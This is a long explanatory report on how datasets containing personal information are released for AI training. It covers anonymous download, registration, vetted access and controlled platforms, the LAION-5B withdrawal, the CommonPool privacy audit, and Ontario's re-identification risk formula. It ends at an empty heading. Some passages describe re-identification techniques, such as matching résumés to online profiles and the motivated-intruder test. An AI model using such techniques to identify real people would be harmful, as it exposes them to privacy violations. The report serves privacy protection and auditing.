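# Access conditions for AI training datasets that contain personal information: anonymous download, registration and vetted access

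## Datasets with personal information and the ways of granting access to them

A training dataset is a collection of examples (texts, images, recordings, tables of measurements) from which a machine learning model learns patterns. Many of these datasets contain information about people, and their publishers must decide who can access them.

Publishers grant access to these datasets in very different ways. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) is an index of 5.85 billion images on the web that anyone could download. Each entry contains a link to an image and the text that accompanied it. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) contains 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and the radiologists' written reports. To open those files, a researcher must apply, pass a check by the staff of PhysioNet (the platform that hosts them), complete a training course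 and sign a contract.

The hospital dataset has a stricter access condition (anything a person must do, prove or promise before getting a dataset) than LAION-5B, even though its data is cleaner. The hospital team had removed names and patient numbers before publishing, while LAION-5B linked to web images that included faces and names. The two datasets differ mostly in where their data came from. Patients had given theirs to a hospital in confidence, while the web images were already public. That is an understandable basis for choosing an access condition, but it doesn't measure the risk to the people in the data.

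### How personal information gets in

Scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, collects personal information even when nobody is looking for it. One example is CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive material, and they supplied download software that blurs faces unless the user turns this off. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, ran detection tools over it and checked the flagged items by eye. They found passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates. From this sample, they estimated that the full collection has at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million faces that the blurring tool missed. They intended their counts as minimums, because the tools miss some items and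 the text search covered mainly English. They also found 142 samples that linked a person's full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of these came from news sites, where the person had probably given the information to a reporter for a single article.

People also donate data. Volunteers have recorded their voices in more than 120 languages for Common Voice, a speech collection run by the Mozilla Foundation. Some also chose to add information about their accent, age and gender, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy*. People can also donate chat logs, which are their saved conversations with a chatbot. Donors know that they are sharing data but may not know everything it contains. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study that found personal information in people's conversations with ChatGPT.

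Other datasets contain records that an institution made for its own purposes or that researchers collected for a study. The chest X-rays, for example, come from patients seen in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, 64,588 people according to MIMIC. The hospital's ethics board waived the requirement to ask for their consent. Schools and workplaces also produce such records, including video of employees' faces and logs of how long pupils spend on an electronic textbook.

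### Why de-identified does not mean anonymous

A direct identifier, such as a name, a passport number or an email address, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an age, an accent or a date of admission, fits many people, but several indirect identifiers together may fit only one. Both kinds are hard to remove from free text because they can appear anywhere in it and in any wording, rather than in a separate column that can be deleted.

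Johnson and colleagues gave each patient a random number and moved each patient's dates to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, keeping the order of events intact. Some X-rays had writing burned into the picture, so the team used software to read it and painted black boxes over anything that looked like a date or a patient identifier. They used a set of rules and a neural network to search the written reports for identifying details, which they replaced with three underscores.

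The result is de-identified data. Data is anonymous only if nobody can work out whom a record describes, and de-identified data falls short of this for two reasons. First, the software may miss something, so PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* requires users to report any information they find that might identify a person. Second, the medical history has to remain for the data to be useful, and someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may recognise that patient's record. PhysioNet's *The MIMIC-CXR Database* cites the clinical detail that remains after de-identification as a reason for care, and requires a formal request for access. Working out whom a de-identified record describes is called re-identification, and Xafis and Labude (2019), in *Openness in Big Data and Data Repositories*, note that it gets easier as more data about everyone accumulates elsewhere.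 They advise against letting participants expect lasting anonymity for genomic data.

Publishers sometimes forbid users to try to identify people in a dataset even when they consider the data hard to link to anyone. Mozilla Data Collective, the site that now distributes Common Voice, describes the recordings in its privacy policy as not reasonably linkable to any individual, but its *Terms of Service* forbid users to try to link them.

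### From anonymous download to the controlled platform

"Freely accessible" may mean only free of charge. TensorFlow uses the phrase for LAION-400M, an earlier image index open to everyone, while *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* describes hospital records that require a training course and a signed agreement. It is safer to go by what the user has to do to get access than by the wording.

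*Biomedical Data Repository Concepts and Management Principles* (Lin, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) calls anonymous download open access and defines it as access without registration, login, payment or justification. "Anonymous" here describes the downloader, and the people in the data may still be identifiable. Nobody decides who gets a copy, and the publisher can at best count downloads. Hong and colleagues could report 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets, including half a million in October 2024 alone, but to find signs of company use they had to read online support requests in which some people mentioned an employer. The publisher also cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation will remove a person's entry from the data it controls, but it can do nothing about old releases that people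 pass around by file sharing.

With registration, anyone can get the data by creating an account, giving contact details and accepting terms. No one reviews who they are or why they want it. Gated datasets on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI datasets, work this way when the publisher chooses automatic approval. Visitors can see the list of files but must request access to open them. For one copy of Common Voice, Hugging Face told users that they must share their contact information and that by clicking they agreed not to try to identify the speakers. The publisher gets a list of users' names and, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, can revoke any user's access at any time. Revoking access prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies already made. The publisher can still use the list to contact people who downloaded the data. According to the Digital Public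 Goods Alliance's entry for Common Voice, *mozilla common voice dataset*, downloaders are tracked because a speaker may later ask to be forgotten.

Under vetted access, which many repositories call controlled access, a person checks the applicant's identity, qualifications or purpose before allowing the download. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes a fairly light version, in which staff look at who the applicant is, may write to a referee, and decide, usually within one or two weeks, whether the person has a legitimate interest in the data. Permission is individual, so a professor may not pass the files to a class. *PublicnEUro (2026)* describes a platform for brain scans that also checks the applicant's country against each dataset's geographical policy and requires a separate application for every dataset. For riskier data, a data access committee usually approves or refuses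 applications. Successful applicants sign a data use agreement, a contract that states what they may and may not do, so the publisher has a checked name and a signature. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (Clifton, Malin and colleagues, 2022) describes access for a fixed period, with renewal on request. But if approved users have downloaded the files, the publisher needs their cooperation to get them back.

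A controlled platform removes this dependence. Users are still vetted, but they analyse the data inside a computing environment that does not let them take individual records away. This environment, also called a trusted research environment or, in some US programmes, an enclave, may be a remote login or a room that researchers have to visit. *It does what it says on the tin (2026)* describes the usual arrangement at national statistics agencies: no internet connection, close supervision, and an output check, in which staff inspect results for anything that could reveal a person before releasing them. Some repositories also record what each user does. When the operator closes an account, the user keeps only what they have already taken out.

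| Access condition | What the user must do | Who decides | What the publisher knows | Withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous download | Nothing | Nobody | A download count, at best | Stops new downloads from the publisher only |
| Registration | Create an account, give contact details, accept terms | Software | Names and addresses as users typed them | Stops new downloads; past users can be contacted |
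| Vetted access | Apply, show identity or purpose, sign an agreement | Staff or a committee | Checked identity, often the stated purpose | Stops new downloads; existing copies depend on the user |
| Controlled platform | Pass vetting, then work inside the platform | Staff or a committee, plus output checkers | The same, and sometimes a log of activity | Ends access to the records |

A single dataset often combines these kinds of access. *WELD (2025)*, a dataset on emotions at work, lets anyone download about 2,000 de-identified records covering five people over 14 days. Academic researchers can get the full set of de-identified records if a committee approves an application with a short proposal, an ethics clearance, a CV and a signed agreement. The face images and raw video never leave the partner organisation.

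In *ReLEAF*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) aim for a form of access to education records between registration and vetting. The custodian knows who the researchers are but does not review their plans before they start. Researchers begin with synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of the real ones. To confirm a finding, a researcher submits code, a reviewer checks it, and the custodian runs it on the real records and returns only the output.

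### What the conditions are meant to prevent

Re-identification is the use that agreements most often forbid by name. PhysioNet's contract begins with it.

Other users may have a harmful purpose. Clearview AI scraped photographs from social media to build a face recognition database, which regulators in several countries found unlawful. A dataset can unintentionally make that sort of surveillance easier. CommonPool's curators published the position of every face they had detected so that software could blur it, but as Hong and colleagues note, the same coordinates let any user extract the faces. People can also use donated voice recordings to train software that imitates people's speech, and genetic data to make claims about inborn differences between races look scientific. Neither of these last two uses requires re-identification, because someone can clone a voice without knowing whose it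 is, and racial pseudoscience makes claims about groups. Removing names therefore doesn't prevent them, and the publisher can only ask users about their purposes or forbid some purposes without being sure that users will comply.

Recipients may also use data in ways that are ordinary in themselves but outside the permitted scope, such as training a commercial product on data meant for research, or selling copies. Scope can be narrow in ways that users do not expect. PhysioNet lets researchers analyse its credentialed data with a language model on their own machines, but restricts sending the records to an outside company's service. In other cases the publisher never properly set the scope. CommonPool's curators wrote that they meant it for academic research, but chose a licence that permits commercial use. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended LAION-5B for academic use only, but the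 developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained on parts of it.

### What each side of the choice offers

Open access lets outsiders inspect a dataset. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool because they didn't need anyone's approval, and some publishers would probably not welcome a request to do such an audit. Open access also lets researchers reproduce each other's work. Before LAION's releases, the large image-text datasets belonged to a few companies. Schuhmann and colleagues used a LAION dataset to come close to the results of CLIP, a model whose training data OpenAI had not released. Finally, open access treats people equally. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models (2026)* warns that restricting access to "qualified researchers" without defining the term gives an advantage to applicants with the resources to navigate the process.

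Restricting access lets the publisher know who has the data and gives it some control over those users, through means that range from a mailing list to a locked platform. It can also keep the data more useful for research. If strangers can download a dataset, the publisher has to alter the records to protect the people in them, and this can make the records useless to researchers. When Ito and others replaced education records with synthetic ones under a strict mathematical privacy guarantee, only 36 per cent of researchers' analyses gave the same result on the real data.

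Even committed advocates of open data accept some limits on access. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) write, "Not every dataset needs to be open access." Some participants in the workshop behind that paper had restricted access because the people in the data asked them to. These datasets tended to be small and personal, such as recordings of living singers. LAION (2024) still considers openness the safest approach, because anyone can inspect the data and report problems, but it released the successor to LAION-5B behind a form that asks for the user's affiliation.

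## Anonymous download: how it works and why it cannot be undone

When LAION published LAION-5B in March 2022, anyone could download the index without filling in a form, then copy it and build on it. Less than two years later, LAION wanted to withdraw it but could remove only the copies it controlled.

### How the copies spread

An open release begins with an upload to one or more hosts. LAION put its table of links and captions on Hugging Face and left backups with The Eye, an online archive, according to the datasheet by Schuhmann and colleagues. The publisher also attaches a licence. LAION chose CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the material, even for profit, if they credit the source. The datasheet warns against using the raw dataset in a finished product or for surveillance, but the licence contains no such conditions. LAION can stop offering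 the table, but it cannot revoke the licence for people who already have a copy and follow the licence's terms.

Other people then copy the dataset. Some put up mirrors, which are complete copies on other websites. Others share the files by torrent, in which each downloader's computer passes pieces to other downloaders, so no single server holds the dataset and nobody can switch off the sharing.

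Users also make new datasets out of old ones. DukeMTMC was a set of surveillance videos for testing software that follows people from one camera to another. Other researchers cropped images of people from the videos to make DukeMTMC-ReID, which is used to test whether software can recognise the same person again. It became much more popular than the original. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 41 derivatives of three face and person datasets. Seven added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness", so a derived dataset can reveal more about the people in it than the original did.

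Finally, developers train models on the data, and deleting the dataset doesn't change those models. A model doesn't store the dataset as files, but Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers got Stable Diffusion to produce images almost identical to some of its training images.

If someone asks to be removed from the dataset, the publisher can easily delete their entry from the official copy. To reach the other copies, the publisher would have to contact everyone who has one, but anonymous download leaves no contact details. Only people who return to the website will see a notice posted there, and users who got the data from a mirror, or under another name, have little reason to visit. A public notice can also do harm if it lists the entries to delete, because any reader can use the list to find the sensitive material.

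*BabelFake* (2026) is a collection of real and faked recordings of people's faces and voices. Its makers plan to give it only to verified academic researchers and to keep a record of who they are. If a participant withdraws, the makers will notify these researchers, whose agreement requires them to delete that person's data. The makers accept that they cannot recall copies and must rely on the researchers to comply, but knowing who has the data lets them pass on the request.

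After an anonymous release, anyone who wants to know where the data went has to look for traces of its use. Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints* describes one way to do this. Harvey, who investigates face recognition datasets, collects the research papers that cite a dataset, often hundreds or thousands of them, and reads each one to see whether the researchers must have downloaded the data. Papers that only used a ready-made model don't count, since their authors may never have had the images. This method will miss a company or a police force that used the data without publishing anything about it.

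### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

The best-documented case of persistent copies concerns two datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which their owners removed from their official sites in 2019 after Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated them and the *Financial Times* covered the story. DukeMTMC contained footage from eight cameras that filmed people on Duke University's campus in 2014 without their consent. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of faces. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) uses DukeMTMC to illustrate how researchers lose control of a dataset once they release it openly.

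To measure use after withdrawal, Peng and colleagues sampled 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild or their derivatives, and recorded whether each paper had used the data. The first two datasets had been withdrawn, while Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection, remained available. For the withdrawn datasets, the sample covered a fifth of the citing papers. Among papers published in 2020, the year after withdrawal, it contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M, including their derivatives. If the sample was representative, there were several hundred such uses that year across all the citing papers. Peng and colleagues regarded their counts as minimums because they knew of no systematic way to find every derivative.

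Peng and colleagues found the complete MS-Celeb-1M still available on two public sites, Academic Torrents and Archive.org. They also found five derived datasets that contained its images and 20 GitHub repositories containing models trained on it. They found no complete copy of DukeMTMC, only two derived datasets that contained its images. Yet researchers in their sample used DukeMTMC data more often than MS-Celeb-1M data. The loss of the original evidently mattered little to people who worked with the derived versions. In an earlier count by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, at least 116 of 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the dataset's removal used a derived dataset.

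These copies spread even though Microsoft's terms allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution of the dataset or its derivatives. People often shared them without the terms. Of 21 GitHub collections with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 18 carried licences that allow commercial use.

The owners might have reduced later use by explaining the withdrawals more clearly. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset because the research challenge was over. One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not through an official channel. Neither owner clearly asked people to stop using the data, and a researcher who found a dead web page could easily have taken it for a technical fault. The 2020 figures record use after these quiet withdrawals, so we can't infer from them how many researchers would have ignored a plain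 request to stop.

Later evidence is less complete, but it shows that the copies have lasted. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched again in December 2022 and found only four projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M, down from 21. The search used the dataset's name as its keyword, which would miss projects that call their data something else, so the real decline may be smaller. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M and two other prominent face datasets as gone from their original sources and adds that people often redistribute such datasets online.

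A withdrawn dataset can become ordinary research material under a different name. In October 2026, seven years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, *How Private is Private?* (2026) still used MS1MV2, a dataset derived from it. The paper has a good purpose, comparing methods of disguising faces, and it publishes no images. It describes MS1MV2 as licensed for research only and says that the licence does not prevent the release of identity keys and file lists made from the dataset.

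The same kind of copying happens with medical images. *DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 74 datasets of brain tumour images on Hugging Face and compared a selection of them, leaving out any whose description mentioned an earlier dataset as its source. Some contained exactly the same images as others. Overlap was more common among datasets with permissive licences or none. The check was small and could not always establish who had copied whom. One dataset with a strict licence, for example, appeared later than the ones it overlapped with. The direction of copying makes little difference to a patient who wants an image removed, because someone who downloads an unlabelled copy cannot know which publisher's notices to watch for.

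### Datasets that contain links instead of files

This problem also applies to LAION-5B and CommonPool, although they contain links and captions rather than images. A user can run a program that visits every address and saves the images it finds. A small laboratory can easily do this. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could download all of LAION-5B in a week.

Anyone who wants a picture removed from the dataset can therefore ask the host website to delete it. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that the image would then disappear from LAION-5B automatically. Hong and colleagues' data on CommonPool allow a check of this claim. Every link in CommonPool worked when its curators assembled it in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the sample had failed. About a third of these failures were dead links. In another 19 per cent of failures, the website refused access,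 sometimes because it now blocked automated downloading while still showing the picture to ordinary visitors. One site that accounts for 0.4 per cent of CommonPool, or about 50 million entries, now requires a login.

So deleting an image at its source keeps it out of later downloads, but its row stays in the table, and the caption may contain the person's name. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that people downloaded earlier. Some of these people have published complete image collections built from LAION's links. LAION states that others made these collections and that it neither hosts nor links to them.

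Images also get copied from site to site. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool linked to a second copy on a different site, so its link would still have worked if the owner had deleted the original post.

Releasing links also makes it harder to say who is responsible. When a patient found photographs from their medical records through LAION-5B and asked to have them removed, a member of LAION answered that the website was responsible, since LAION did not host the images. That was accurate, but it left the patient to deal with a website that may not have known the pictures were in a training dataset.

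### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

LAION had a serious reason for publishing, because public datasets were much smaller than those companies used. OpenAI had trained CLIP, which matches images with text, on 400 million pairs, and Google had used 6.6 billion for a similar model. The nearest public equivalent had 100 million. With LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote, researchers "no longer have to be part of a few selected institutions" to study such models. Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, provided the money, so there was commercial interest in the data from the start, regardless of what the datasheet advised.

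In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that the index contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION puts the number of links to confirmed or likely material at 1,008. Thiel's team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists kept by child protection organisations, and did not view the images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or to stop its distribution, when no central body hosts the data.

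LAION took the dataset down on 19 December, the date it gives for the report. LAION (2023) called the removal temporary and, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, added that European law required the immediate deletion of such material. It also removed the derived versions it knew of and could reach, and urged everyone else to delete the dataset or clean their own copies. The owners of the face datasets never made such a request. LAION had no list of users to send its request to, and nobody can say how many complied.

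The cleaning took eight months. In March 2023, LAION had computed a fingerprint, or hash, for each image to guard against people swapping the picture behind a link, so it could compare its index with the child protection organisations' lists without opening any of the links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION treats this as an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead by then. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children, though it could not confirm a problem with all of them.

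The result, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries. LAION urged everyone with an old copy to move to the new version. To avoid downloading everything again, users could compare their table with the new one and delete any entries the new one lacked. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries with a stricter filter for suspicious content, so the difference between the two versions does not reveal which links led to illegal images. This approach avoids the problem of the public deletion list and would work for personal information too, but it depends on users hearing about the new version and taking the trouble to update their copies.

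The new version can no longer be downloaded anonymously. According to LAION's announcement, users must state their affiliation and consent to using potentially disturbing data for research purposes. In May 2026, users of the repository for the English-language part had to log in, agree to share their contact information with LAION and accept the conditions before opening the files. The re-release of the smaller LAION-400M has the same requirements. LAION mentions no review of the applicant's purpose in its announcement. The Apache 2.0 licence still allows commercial use, although LAION strongly advises against using the data in industry.

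Some old copies are no longer available. The former address of the English-language index now leads to the gated version. Hugging Face has also blocked at least two copies of the original that other users had uploaded, with a notice directing visitors to Re-LAION. A large host can block copies on its own site, but it cannot remove those shared by torrent or stored on private disks.

Models trained on the original dataset also remained online. While Hugging Face listed one part of the dataset as disabled at its author's request, LAION's page for that part still showed models that developers had trained on it, some with thousands of downloads. The English-language Re-LAION page lists 33 models. Several date from 2023, before Re-LAION existed, so their developers must have used an earlier version.

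### What the CommonPool audit found

While the Stanford investigation looked for one kind of illegal image, Hong and colleagues looked for ordinary personal information. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest published version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, using the default settings as its curators intended. Software extracted any text visible in the images, and a Microsoft tool flagged names, card numbers and similar details in that text and in the captions. The tool raised many false alarms, so the researchers checked its results by eye.

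The researchers checked résumés most thoroughly. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and obviously invented ones left 805. The researchers then searched for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news item under the same name matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city or year of graduation. This left 168 résumés in a sample of one thousandth of the collection, which suggests about 168,000 in the whole. The published figure of at least 136,000 is the lower end of a range that extends to 200,000. Two thirds of the 168 gave a physical address, and some mentioned a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children.

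To estimate the number of unblurred faces, the team ran the curators' face detector and a commercial one from Amazon on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 images, only Amazon's software found a face. The team inspected these and found real people in 854, which suggests that the full collection contains between 100 and 119 million such images. Most of these faces occupy less than 400 square pixels, roughly 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But the sample also contained many clear ones, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

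Rarer and more troubling finds included credit cards with the security code visible, children's passports and birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed whose caption gave the child's full name and condition. Some photographs also carried hidden camera data showing exactly where they were taken, and sometimes a full name, which blurring faces does not remove.

Nobody knows how many people now have this material. The 2.2 million downloads include those of much smaller subsets, and one person or automated script may account for many downloads. However many people there are, the curators could not warn them about the children's passports, because the curators don't know who they are.

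### Could registered or vetted users have done these audits?

The history of LAION-5B supports LAION's argument that openness helps people find problems. Stanford and Human Rights Watch could examine the dataset without LAION's permission, and LAION corrected the index because of what they found. No outsider could do the same for the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) severely criticised an earlier LAION dataset in *Multimodal datasets*, but they also argued that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, since it does little about the underlying problems. They worried more about the large collections that companies never show to anyone. Strangers can't search a private collection, but it may well contain just as many passports, and no outsider can check.

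All this is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but a weaker one for making that access anonymous. Thiel and Hong's team published under their own names and had university affiliations, and they could have filled in a registration form in a few minutes. LAION's conditions for Re-LAION explicitly allow safety analysis by trained researchers. LAION is committed to openness and now asks users who they are, which suggests that it sees no great conflict between registration and scrutiny. Some investigations didn't need the data at all. Peng and colleagues, for example, worked from published papers and public code, and a list of registered users would have made their job easier.

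The terms of registration could hinder audits more than the registration form itself. Hong and colleagues confirmed the résumés in their audit by looking people up on LinkedIn. Many agreements forbid any attempt to identify the people in a dataset, and a strict publisher could have treated those searches as a breach. A publisher who wants audits would have to write an exception for them.

A publisher could also give auditors only a sample, which would reveal common problems, but finding rare ones takes the whole index. A sample was enough for Hong and colleagues, who worked with a thousandth of CommonPool. It would not have worked for Thiel, because a random thousandth of LAION-5B would have contained, on average, one of the 1,008 links.

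Vetting is a bigger obstacle, because the auditor has to ask permission, often from the organisation whose work is under examination. The publisher may refuse, or may have rules that exclude the right person. Under BabelFake's rule, which admits only verified researchers at academic institutions, Human Rights Watch could not have applied for LAION-5B, and the 399 links might have stayed in the dataset. The patient who found their own medical photographs would not have qualified either. For people like that, a public search page would be enough, and access to the full files could stay restricted. LAION used to run such a page, but it has gone offline. Hong and colleagues point out that strangers can also use such a tool to search for other people's pictures.

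## How access conditions change the risk of re-identification

The CommonPool audit turned up people whose names were in plain view. When a publisher has removed the names, re-identification takes some effort, and access conditions can make it less likely that anyone tries. Specialists in disclosure control, the practice of publishing data about people without revealing who they are, express this as a product:

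probability of re-identification = probability of an attempt × probability of success if someone tries

Changing the data, for example by deleting exact ages, makes an attempt to re-identify someone less likely to succeed, while access conditions mostly make an attempt less likely. They exclude some people and deter the others with possible penalties. A coarse version of a dataset released to everyone may therefore carry the same risk as a detailed version released to a few people under contract.

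IPC Ontario's *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016) is an influential official version of this method, written for public bodies in the Canadian province. It draws largely on the work of Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data. Ontario's privacy commissioner published an expanded edition in October 2025. *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025), an article by the Canadian law firm BLG, reports that the new edition keeps the same formula. The attempt probabilities below come from the 2016 edition and the thresholds from the 2025 one.

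### How the calculation works

The chance that an attempt at re-identification succeeds depends on how many records look alike. In a table with one row per person, some columns hold indirect identifiers, such as gender, age and education. Rows with the same values in those columns form a group. Suppose the table contains five 35-year-old men with degrees. A neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table can only guess which row is his, with a one-in-five chance of being right. IPC Ontario therefore sets the chance of success at 1 divided by the size of the group. The publisher can enlarge small groups by replacing exact values with ranges, such as ages 45 to 49, or by deleting values.

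For a public release, which means anonymous download, the probability of a re-identification attempt is 1. Anyone can get the data without promising anything, and some people attack datasets for publicity, to show that it can be done. They will go for the easiest record, so the publisher has to calculate the risk from the smallest group in the table. *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l’anonymisation des renseignements personnels* (Palisson, 2026), a critique of the new edition of Ontario's anonymization guide, quotes the commissioner's advice that publishers should expect an attempt either immediately or at some future date, since people keep copies after a dataset is withdrawn. The DukeMTMC videos support that reasoning, because they stayed in circulation long after their withdrawal.

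A non-public release corresponds to vetted access with a signed agreement. The publisher estimates the chance of three events: the recipient deliberately tries to identify someone, the recipient recognises an acquaintance by accident, or outsiders get the data through a security breach. The publisher uses the highest of the three as the probability of an attempt. The estimate for a deliberate attempt depends on the recipient's controls, such as staff training, audit logs and deletion dates, which the publisher grades as high, medium or low, and on a grade for the recipient's motives and capacity. The probability is 0.05 for a recipient with strong controls and little motive or skill, and 0.6 for a motivated, capable recipient with weak controls.

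The 2016 edition also has a semi-public model, which corresponds to registration. The commissioner thought that the terms users accept were hard to enforce, so publishers must assume that users have strong motives to re-identify people and that controls are weak at best. Under these assumptions, the probability of a re-identification attempt is 0.6 or more.

The publisher compares the resulting risk with a threshold. BLG reports that the 2025 edition requires a risk below 5 per cent if re-identification would seriously invade people's privacy, and allows up to 9 per cent if the invasion would be slight. The 2016 edition allowed 10 per cent for the mildest cases. How serious the invasion would be depends on how sensitive and detailed the data is, how many people it covers and what harm they might suffer.

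Suppose the smallest group in a table has five people and the threshold is 0.09. The recipient has signed a contract and has medium controls, but is motivated and capable, so the probability of an attempt is 0.4. The risk is 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.08, which is just below the threshold. If the publisher offered the same table for anonymous download, the risk would be 1 × 1/5 = 0.20. To meet the threshold, the publisher would have to merge groups until the smallest had at least 11 people, because 1/11 is about 0.09, or at least 12 if 0.0909 is not rounded down. The table below extends the example to other recipients and to the stricter threshold.

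| Access condition | Attempt probability | Risk with groups of 5 | Smallest group at a 9% threshold | Smallest group at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous download | 1 | 0.20 | 11 | 20 |
| Registration | 0.6 | 0.12 | 7 | 12 |
| Contract, medium controls, motivated and capable recipient | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5 | 8 |
| Contract, strong controls, recipient with little motive or skill | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 | 3 |

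In the last row, the formula alone would permit groups of one, in which every person is unique. IPC Ontario prevents this with a separate minimum, usually three people per group. For contracted recipients, it also uses the average risk across all rows of the dataset instead of the risk in the smallest group, so the figures for contracts are on the cautious side.

The figures for registration probably understate the risk for many gated datasets. The 2016 edition says publishers should treat a release as public when they cannot identify the people who download it, and an automatic form accepts any name a visitor types. The 2025 edition has no obvious category for such forms. DWW's *Ontario releases updated deidentification guidelines*, a law firm's summary, lists its release models as public, non-public within an organisation, and non-public to outsiders. A publisher who asks for contact details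 but never checks them would be wise to de-identify the data as if for anonymous download.

A contract also does little to prevent accidental recognition. IPC Ontario estimates the chance that a recipient knows someone in the data as 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the share of the population with the condition the dataset covers and m is the number of people the recipient knows well, typically about 150. For a condition that affects 2 per cent of the population, the chance is 95 per cent. The risk with groups of five would then be 0.19, almost the same as for a public release, however trustworthy the recipient. For a condition that affects one person in a thousand, the chance of knowing someone is only 14 per cent. The formula overestimates this chance for a dataset from a single hospital, since most of the recipient's friends with the condition would have gone elsewhere. It still shows that vetting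 is much less effective against accidental recognition than against deliberate attempts to identify someone.

### More recipients, more chances of a leak

The Ontario method accounts for a breach at the recipient's premises, but a popular dataset may have hundreds of recipients, and a single leak can expose the data to everyone. If n recipients each leak independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, with 1,500 recipients and an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance for each, it is about 78 per cent.

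A leak turns a contracted release into a public one. In the example with groups of five, the risk was 0.08 under contract and 0.20 in public. Weighting these by the chance of a leak gives an average of about 0.17, nearly twice the threshold of 0.09. On the same assumptions, the average passes the threshold at about 87 recipients. These figures apply only if someone who wants to identify people finds the leaked files before the publisher can get them taken down, which won't always happen.

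When each recipient's chance of leaking the data is small, the chance of at least one leak depends almost entirely on that probability multiplied by the number of recipients. A publisher who halves each recipient's chance of a leak but admits twice as many recipients has gained almost nothing. A controlled platform reduces the risk because users don't hold the files, so they have much less to lose or post by mistake.

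In practice, leaks by different recipients are not independent. Recipients use the same software, follow the same instructions and copy each other's code, so one bad default setting could cause many leaks at once. For a given p, this clustering makes it less likely that any leak will occur, but if one does, the publisher may have several to deal with together. A first leak may also lead the publisher to tighten the rules, which makes later ones rarer. Differences in how careful recipients are, however, make the chance of at least one leak slightly higher than if everyone had the average p. The probability p also needs a time limit, since someone who keeps the files for ten years has more opportunities to lose them than someone who deletes them after one.

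### Testing free text by trying to identify people

The group-size calculation needs columns, so it can't count similar records among interview transcripts, chat logs or doctors' notes. The 2025 guidelines also assume one row per person, as Palisson notes, whereas a chat log may contain hundreds of messages from the same user. For documents, ehealthinformation.ca's *Text De-identification Webinar* treats any identifier that the software missed as a route to re-identification. This rule covers leftover names and dates, but not people who can be identified from their story after every name has been removed.

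The UK Information Commissioner's Office proposed another approach, the motivated-intruder test, in a 2012 code of practice. The test is whether a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data could do so. This person starts with no prior knowledge and has no hacking skills. They can use the internet, libraries and public records and can question people who might know more, but they do not commit burglary. A publisher can work through the test on paper or recruit someone to play the intruder. According to the foreword to a framework from UKAN (2020), the UK's anonymisation network, the regulator learned from working on the code that there isn't always a definite line between personal and non-personal data.

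The test gives evidence about whether re-identification would succeed when there is no group size to use. It is less cautious than the Ontario method in that it leaves out neighbours or colleagues who already know something about the person. Its result also depends on what a reasonably competent person can do, which language models with web search have changed.

#### The Anthropic interviews

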